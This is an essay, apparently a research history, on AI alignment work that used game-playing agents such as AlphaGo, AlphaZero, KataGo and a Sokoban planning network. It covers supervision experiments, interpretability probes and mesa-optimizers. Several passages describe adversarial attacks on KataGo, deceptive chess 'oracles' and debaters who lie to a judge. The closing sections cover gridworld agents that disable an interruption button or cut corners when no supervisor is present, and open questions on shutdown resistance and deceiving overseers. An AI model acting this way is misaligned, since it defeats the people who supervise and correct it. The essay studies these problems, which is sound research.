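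In a longer critique in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, similarly argued that a precise formal criterion for success keeps AlphaGo aligned with winning. To show what could happen without one, he imagined a recurrent network that plays somewhat better Go when it runs for longer. A second network learns to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps. The first then runs for another 200 steps from there, and so on. If the first network stops improving after running for a certain time, this process cannot improve it further, and nothing outside the process shows whether its play is getting better or worse.

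Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. So he and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether human thought stalls like Yudkowsky's imagined network, and experiments with Go programs would do little to settle that.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a system inherits the good intentions of its parts. He argued that if thousands of kind people each do one small step of a computation that none of them understands, their kindness has no effect on what the computation does. Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization and combine them in ways that add none. He accepted that a group of aligned agents could still do unaligned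 optimization. He wanted to find simple tasks where his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differed so that they could run experiments.

Yudkowsky argued that building a program that imitates the Go master Shūsaku so well that no scholar can tell the difference is harder than building one that beats him. DeepMind's results fit this, since its programs were already beating professionals while its network trained on human games still failed to predict almost half of human players' moves. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning could detect bad side effects, and that other methods could find the situations where the model was most likely to fail.

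### Measuring alignment and capability separately

Most people judge a Go program only by how often it wins. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, pointed out that this combines two qualities, capability and alignment. A program can be aligned but weak, if it is best described as trying to win but loses to moderately skilled players. It can also be capable but misaligned, if it is very good at bringing about something other than a win. A programmer could build this second kind by giving MCTS a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily.

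Go researchers could therefore create misalignment deliberately and measure it. For example, they could train a value network to predict how many stones the program will capture, then combine it with a strong search. Captures would measure the program's capability, and wins would indicate how well its objective matched the intended one. A supervisor would have to work out from the program's moves which objective it had.

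AlexMennen also applies this to AlphaGo Zero. If the value network overrates some bad positions, the search steers towards them, but it also tends to reveal that they lead to worse positions than the network predicted. Searching therefore improves both alignment and capability. Retraining makes both slightly worse because the network only approximates the search, but this loss is smaller than the gain from searching, so the program improves overall. For Christiano's strategy to work in the same way, each round of amplification must correct any alignment problems that the previous retraining created.

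The ring attack on KataGo suggests that this condition can fail even in Go, because the attack exploits an error that remained after a great deal of training. Supervision by a human would probably leave more errors uncorrected than scoring by the rules of Go does.

### Hiding the result from the supervisor

A game with a perfect referee is a poor test of supervision if training uses the referee's verdict, because the system then has little need of a supervisor. It becomes a much better test if only the experimenter knows the result. Such an experiment could work as follows:

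1. The experimenter chooses a weak player, or an early version of the program, as the supervisor.
2. The supervisor compares possible moves in unfinished games, without finding out who won.
3. A new network trains on these judgements alone.
4. The experimenter plays full games with the trained network and counts its wins.

One way to measure success is the share of the gap in strength that the supervised network closes,

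(R − R₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

where R₀ is the supervisor's rating, R₁ is the rating of the same network trained on game results, and R is its rating after training on the supervisor's judgements. If these are 1,500, 3,000 and 2,100, the supervised network closes 40% of the gap. The experimenter could then see whether this share rises when the supervisor gets help, such as a list of likely continuations or a second program that criticises the first. If the supervisor's approval rose while the network's results got worse, the network would be learning to make moves that merely look good.

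AlphaGo Zero's finished network would be unsuitable for training in this experiment because it had already learned from millions of game results. It would be more useful as the supervisor's assistant. In some versions of the test, the experimenter would have to hide the network's predicted chance of winning from the supervisor, since that number reveals much of what the supervisor is supposed to judge.

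Go is well suited to testing whether a weak judge can recognize a stronger player's good decisions, because the experimenter can check the answers. The other half of the problem Leike and colleagues describe is whether people can convey what they want. Go is much less suited to testing this, because everybody already knows that the aim is to win. No one seems to have published an experiment of this design on AlphaGo's or AlphaZero's networks.

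### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

A supervisor who can't judge a move by looking at the board might do better knowing something about why the network chose it. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied whether AlphaZero's chess network represents positions in terms that people use. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, and one was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

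They wrote or collected functions for well over a hundred chess concepts, including whether a player is in check and how freely the pieces can move. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network from different stages of training.

For many concepts, the probes did badly on an untrained network and much better after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy typically rose over the first ten or so of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation from the difference in the number of each type of piece. By 128,000 steps, the fitted piece values were close to those in chess textbooks.

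AlphaZero had therefore learned many concepts that a chess player could recognize, without seeing any human games. But the probes show only correlation, and they are least informative in the later layers. In those layers, an automatic search for recurring patterns of activity found many that McGrath and colleagues could not explain. Some familiar concepts also became harder to read as AlphaZero got stronger. For example, the match between its activations and Stockfish's assessment of threats first improved and then declined.

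Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar pattern in a different network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. A supervisor who relies on familiar concepts might therefore understand the early stages of a decision better than the final ones. A low score doesn't prove that a concept is absent, though, because the network may store it in a form the method can't detect.

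McGrath and colleagues also found that a network's confidence in one move can mislead, because another move may be just as good. In one well-known chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the alternative nearly as high a probability.

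### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, *v*, with one weight for each activation in a layer. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line it had also considered. They required that, at every step *t*,

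v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations in the preferred and the worse line. The concept is then more strongly present in the line AlphaZero chose. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Many choices of *v* satisfy these conditions, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most of the entries at zero.

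Most of these candidates were of little use, and Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving it. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed *v* better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

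Four leading grandmasters tested the remaining concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the grandmasters as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Without being told what the concepts were, each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of them, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

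| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so the detour only seems to waste time. AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

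The gains are encouraging but uncertain. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is treated as one observation, their counts give a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average less than three standard errors above zero instead of about seven.

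The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves, so the participants may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think experienced grandmasters are less prone to it. The second set of puzzles might have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

The study is also limited as a test of supervision because it counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Participants therefore learned to predict the program, not to judge when it was wrong. A follow-up could mix AlphaZero's best moves with mistakes that look just as strange, and ask grandmasters to tell them apart before and after studying AlphaZero's ideas. If they improved, the teaching would have made them better supervisors.

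### Choosing whether to trust an adviser

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes an experiment in which each chess player gets one AI adviser, called an oracle, chosen at random. A friendly oracle's goal is for the player to win, and a deceptive oracle's goal is for the player to lose. Both kinds are much stronger than either player. The player doesn't know which kind they have, so they have to decide whether to trust its advice.

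Suppose the player wins half of their games without advice, 99% when following a friendly oracle and 1% when following a deceptive one. Someone who always follows the advice still wins only half of their games on average, so the oracle is useless to them. Now suppose the player correctly identifies either type of oracle with probability *q*, and ignores any oracle they distrust. Their chance of winning is

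0.255 + 0.49 · q

This is 50% at q = 0.5, where the player is guessing, and rises to about 65% at q = 0.8 and about 75% at q = 1. The whole benefit comes from the player's ability to tell the oracles apart.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* also discusses the effects of a growing skill gap between oracle and player. A stronger friendly oracle can suggest better moves, but more of them will look strange, as move 37 did, and the player may reject them. A stronger deceptive oracle can find bad moves that look more natural. A friendly oracle might therefore do best by recommending the strongest move the player can understand.

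Members of LessWrong, an online forum, tried a version of this in 2023 with human chess players as the honest and dishonest advisers. They played far too few games to estimate how often a dishonest adviser succeeds.

A player with two advisers could let them criticise each other's suggestions. *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposes training AI systems to argue opposing sides before a human judge, warns that the debaters need to be about equally strong. Otherwise the stronger one may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Self-play systems make it easy to match the debaters, because both can use the same weights. With an AlphaZero-style program, an experimenter could gradually increase the dishonest adviser's simulations per move and record how large its advantage must be before the player starts to follow the wrong advice.

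## Was access what held safety research back?

From May 2018, anyone could download a superhuman Go program. But the first successful attack on such a program came in 2022, and the studies of ladders in Go and look-ahead in chess followed in 2023 and 2024. Closed weights therefore can't explain most of the delay in research on the board games. They are a much better explanation for the lack of outside work on OpenAI Five, which still has no open counterpart of similar strength.

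At least six obstacles could have held research back:

| Possible obstacle | When it eased | Does it fit the dates? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Go: 2018. StarCraft II: 2020–2021. Dota 2: never | Badly for Go and chess, well for Dota 2 |
| Training cost | 2019, when a strong Go program cost about $31,000 to train | Only for experiments that needed a new agent |
| Missing concepts | 2019, with adversarial policies and mesa-optimizers | Partly, up to 2019 |
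| Missing interpretability methods | 2016 for probes, 2020 for activation patching and the logit lens | Partly, up to 2020 |
| Few researchers | Gradually, in the early 2020s | Well |
| Doubts that game agents would teach much | Never entirely | Plausibly, but it is hard to test |

### What was still missing in 2019?

The attacks on KataGo are the clearest test, because they needed no interpretability methods. By mid-2019, Wu had released KataGo's code and networks, and Gleave and colleagues had shown how to train an adversary against a frozen victim. The passing attack needed only about $1,200 of computing, which a student could have afforded, yet nobody published one for another three years. Cost better explains the delay in finding the ring attack, since the strongest version took over a hundred times as much computing.

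Missing concepts explain more of the delay before 2019 than lack of access does. A researcher with AlphaGo's weights in 2017 could have tested whether it preferred safe wins to large ones, because that test requires only an everyday idea of a goal. But Hubinger and colleagues did not publish their definition of a mesa-optimizer until June 2019. The term "goal misgeneralization", which covers failures such as an agent heading for red objects instead of doors, became common only around 2022.

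The history of interpretability methods gives mixed evidence. Linear probes date from 2016, so researchers could have used them to look for future moves in Leela Zero as soon as it played well. Activation patching arrived only in 2020, and Du applied it to Leela Zero within about three years, which is not a long delay.

A shortage of researchers fits the dates better than a lack of access does. Adam Gleave co-wrote the 2019 study of simulated robots, the 2022 attack on KataGo and the 2024 study of its defences. In 2022 he also co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that produced much of the work on planning in Sokoban described below. Since one person is connected to so many of the main studies, the field probably had few people who wanted to do this kind of work and knew how.

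FAR.AI's search for planning networks also started late. According to *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, it began in February 2023, when a researcher trained a network on mazes, hoping to find examples of mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues had introduced that concept more than three and a half years earlier. DeepMind had presented a promising candidate, a network that plays Sokoban, at a major conference in 2019. But in the forum discussion of *Pacing Outside the Box*, FAR.AI's 2024 announcement of an open copy, one of the researchers said he had found out about DeepMind's network only about a year earlier, a delay that closed weights can't explain.

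The same discussion contains some evidence that access did matter. One commenter called DeepMind's network one of the best examples of a mesa-optimizer and regretted that it was closed source. The announcement says that there were plenty of good ideas for experiments but that very few had been carried out, partly because researchers lacked a clear example to study. If DeepMind had released the network in 2019, someone might have noticed it sooner, and FAR.AI would not have had to rebuild it.

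### What did the companies' own safety researchers study?

DeepMind and OpenAI both employed safety researchers in this period. Silver had said that AlphaGo remained available inside DeepMind as a test-bed, so DeepMind's safety team could probably have used it, although the company has not said so. If access had been the main obstacle, people inside the companies should have published safety studies of the famous agents. They mostly used much simpler systems:

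| Year | Company | Subject | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI | An agent that circles to collect points instead of finishing a race | A boat-racing game |
| 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Learning a reward from human choices between video clips | Atari games and simulated robots |
| 2017 | DeepMind | Eight tests of safe behaviour | Gridworlds, which are tiny games on a grid |
| 2018 | DeepMind and OpenAI | Learning a reward from human choices and demonstrations | Atari games |
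| 2018 | OpenAI | Debate and iterated amplification | Images of handwritten digits; small algorithmic problems |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Learning from human preferences about text | GPT-2 |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Learning to avoid hazards | Simulated robots |

The study of OpenAI Five's memory is an exception, but it came from people who had helped build the agent. DeepMind's study of chess knowledge in AlphaZero first appeared in late 2021, about four years after AlphaZero itself. Access made both studies possible, but it was not enough to make such work common.

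The companies gave reasons for using simple systems, though neither seems to have explained why it did not use AlphaGo or AlphaStar. In the 2017 work on human choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons between short clips, made in less than an hour. Atari games were useful because they keep a score, which the researchers could hide from the agent during training and then use to measure what it had learned.

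DeepMind's paper "AI Safety Gridworlds" says that simple environments make learning easy and limit confounding factors. It also describes the gridworlds as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves in one is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting.

Another reason, which these teams left unstated, is that researchers testing a new way of learning a reward have to train a new agent each time they change the method. AlphaGo's finished weights would have been little help. Even DeepMind could not have repeated a 40-day run for every variation, whereas an Atari agent takes days at most to train.

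Working on learning from human preferences was probably not a mistake, because the method later became a standard part of training chatbots. But that work left other questions unanswered, such as whether AlphaGo's network planned ahead or had weaknesses that an adversary could find. A separate team with access to the weights could have studied those questions with few resources.

### A planning network small enough to take apart

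Research on Sokoban is the best evidence that researchers didn't need AlphaGo or OpenAI Five to study learned planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

DeepMind's network has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. Its memory is a grid with the same layout as the board. It has no search program and no model of the game, and learns by trial and error. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) report in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* that it solved 99% of the easiest set of test levels after a billion training steps. They looked only at its behaviour to judge whether it planned. It coped with new levels, learned from relatively little data, and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. They released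 the levels, some videos and a playable demo.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, rebuilt the network at FAR.AI and released their version with its code. It has 1.29 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five. Its size makes it possible to estimate the computing. Each of the three layers has about 149,000 weights, which the network applies at 100 squares, three times per move. Counting a multiplication and an addition for each weight, one move takes

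3 × 149,000 × 100 × 3 × 2 ≈ 0.27 billion operations

Training on a move takes roughly three times as much computation as choosing it, and the Sokoban network trained on two billion moves. Its updates therefore took about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.02 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI Five's updates took 770 petaflop/s-days, about 40,000 times as much. Pascutto's graphics card could have done the whole Sokoban run in about three weeks at a tenth of its peak speed.

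Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues found the replication challenging. They had to write to DeepMind's researchers, who confirmed that some of the network sizes in DeepMind's paper were typographical errors. In an earlier attempt by another team, the network had learned more slowly than DeepMind's and never became as good. Withholding the code and weights thus caused extra work even when training took little compute.

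Extra computing time helped the copy too. Six extra computing steps at the start raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. The agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although each move reduced its reward by 0.1. When the researchers gave it six extra computing steps at the start, about 75% of the circles in the first five moves disappeared. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) also reports that 82% of circles disappeared when the network got the same number of extra steps just before it would have started one. This is good evidence that most of the circling serves to gain computing time.

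### Can researchers change the plan?

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own version of the Sokoban agent on 250 million moves, an eighth as many as FAR.AI used. They then trained linear probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on the network's memory predicted this far better than probes on the board. The study of OpenAI Five did not include this comparison.

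Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added numbers to its memory that, according to the probes, represented "never go here" along the short route and movement towards the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. Similar changes made it push a box the long way round in 56–81% of cases. Random changes of about the same size worked in 4–34%.

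These were simple, handmade levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results on difficult ones. Their probes predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the planned direction of a box changed what the agent did with it 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't obviously trap the box, the rate rose to 82.5%.

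Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain much of how the network builds its plan. Out of 96 channels in its memory, 59 store future movements. A "right" channel, for instance, is active on squares from which the agent intends to push a box to the right. The calculation works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks a few likely movements next to the boxes and the targets.
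2. Learned weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase its last few steps.
4. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 channels chosen at random. When the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the agent could solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

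This is a much fuller account than anyone has produced for Leela Chess Zero. It is less clear whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. In their 2026 slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque and Garriga-Alonso call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" and report finding its plans, a model of how moves change the board, and "sort of a value function". But the 2024 study had found no sign that the network gives each plan a value and picks the best, a negative result it reported with low confidence. Competition between paths is a kind of selection, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicit objective. Nobody has shown that this network pursues anything other than solving the levels.

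Small agents have also produced clear examples of wrong goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained one on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Their test was the red-door experiment in practice, and it didn't need a famous agent or a large budget.

### What can a small agent not replace?

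Some alignment questions are about superhuman skill itself. One is whether very strong agents are safe from adversaries, which attacks on weak simulated robots could not settle. Another is how people supervise a system that knows more than they do. Researchers could not study this with the Sokoban agent, because it solved only one or two of the 40 levels tested from a well-known collection for human players, and anyone can check whether it has put the boxes in the right places.

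Findings from the Sokoban network may also not generalize. Its memory is laid out like the board, so a plan for one square is stored at that square. OpenAI Five's memory is one long list of numbers with no such layout, and a plan to attack a tower might be much harder to find in it. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Pacing Outside the Box* says that Leela Chess Zero is probably planning too, but that its method is likely to be much more complicated.

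Small agents were good substitutes for large ones in studying how a network can learn to plan, and they are still the best place to develop methods. They can't show whether the same mechanism appears in a network a hundred times larger, or whether stronger agents still make the same kinds of errors. From about 2018, outside researchers could use open programs to answer both questions for Go and chess, but they had nothing comparable to OpenAI Five for studying agents that act in real time with hidden information.

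### Which questions do the games not contain?

Full access to all four systems would still have left some central alignment questions untouched:

- **Would the agent resist being shut down?** Neither Go nor Dota 2 has an off switch. AlphaStar defends its buildings because losing them all loses the game, so training directly rewards it for surviving. This says nothing about whether it would resist a programmer.
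- **Would it deceive its overseer?** In StarCraft II an agent can hide an army from its opponent. But the opponent is supposed to be deceived and has no power to retrain the agent.
- **Would it avoid harm that nobody had told it to avoid?** Nothing in a game of Go matters except the result.
- **Would it ask what people want when instructions are unclear?** The agents had no way to ask, and the rules already say who wins.

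DeepMind's gridworlds contain very simple versions of the first two of these. In one, a square on the way to the goal sometimes stops the agent, which can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. In another, the agent can take a shortcut that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Neither of the two standard learning algorithms DeepMind tested behaved safely in all eight worlds.

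An experimenter could have added an off switch to StarCraft II. But AlphaStar's existing weights would have been of limited use, because the agent had never learned what the switch does. The experimenter would have had to train it further in the altered game. This would have been worthwhile only if they expected a strong agent to behave differently from a weak one, for example by disabling the switch in a way its designers had not foreseen.

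### Did researchers expect game agents to be useful?

In March 2016, participants in a forum thread called *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* discussed, during the match, whether MIRI should change its approach. MIRI mainly did mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason. One participant suggested studying the strengths and weaknesses of modern neural networks to predict which parts of the safety problem would become easier or harder, and asked if anyone at MIRI was doing this. Another asked what MIRI would do with the results. MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, and neural network researchers had little incentive to work on hard safety problems instead of racing to the next milestone.

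This reply expresses doubt that MIRI was the right organization to act on the experiments, but doesn't dispute that they would be informative. The concern was reasonable in 2016, but it gave a university group or a company's safety team less reason to avoid them.

Others defended theory on its merits. In another forum debate, a researcher who worked with MIRI argued that it makes sense to first find a design that would be safe given unlimited computing power, then ask which practical algorithms could replace its parts. A critic replied that theory and practice usually advance together, and that real AI would probably look nothing like the idealized designs. Someone who accepted the researcher's argument would have had little reason to spend a year studying AlphaGo's weights.

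A 2018 essay, written after a workshop on AI safety, objected more directly to experiments on current systems, calling the problem a "paradigmatic gap". Its analogy was New York in the 1890s, where manure from over 100,000 horses seriously threatened health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses, which made those solutions irrelevant and brought dangers the planner could not have foreseen.

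AI safety researchers could waste effort in the same two ways, by working on a problem that later systems don't have or by finding a solution that works only for current ones. The essay lists features of machine learning that might disappear, including separate phases of training and use, fixed lists of possible actions, and clearly defined tasks. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five have all of these, so the argument applies especially strongly to them. Reviewers replied that safety research might carry over to new kinds of systems. The author agreed about the most philosophical work but was not convinced about the rest.

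By 2020, the success of large language models had led some people to worry that much safety work would help with a hypothetical kind of AI rather than the kind people were building, as one participant in an online discussion felt. Another participant imagined a small organization that had spent the 2010s trying to align scaled-up versions of 2010 AI designs. Its early results might have attracted talent and money that it could later have put into deep learning. But its work might also have produced nothing useful, and by 2015 it might have been ridiculed for sticking to outdated methods.

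The paradigm changed after 2019, though less than the horse analogy implies. Language models replaced game agents as the main subject of AI research, but both are neural networks, and several methods moved between the two fields. Researchers applied learning from human preferences to Atari games and later to chatbots, and they used activation patching on language models before trying it on Go and chess networks. Bush and colleagues justify their work on Sokoban partly by citing DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to correct its own reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning.

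A researcher choosing a project in 2018 could not have known this. Doubts about the relevance of game agents may well have kept people from studying them, and after 2019 language models were a more attractive alternative. But it is hard to say how much these doubts mattered compared with the shortage of researchers, because people seldom publish why they decided not to run an experiment.
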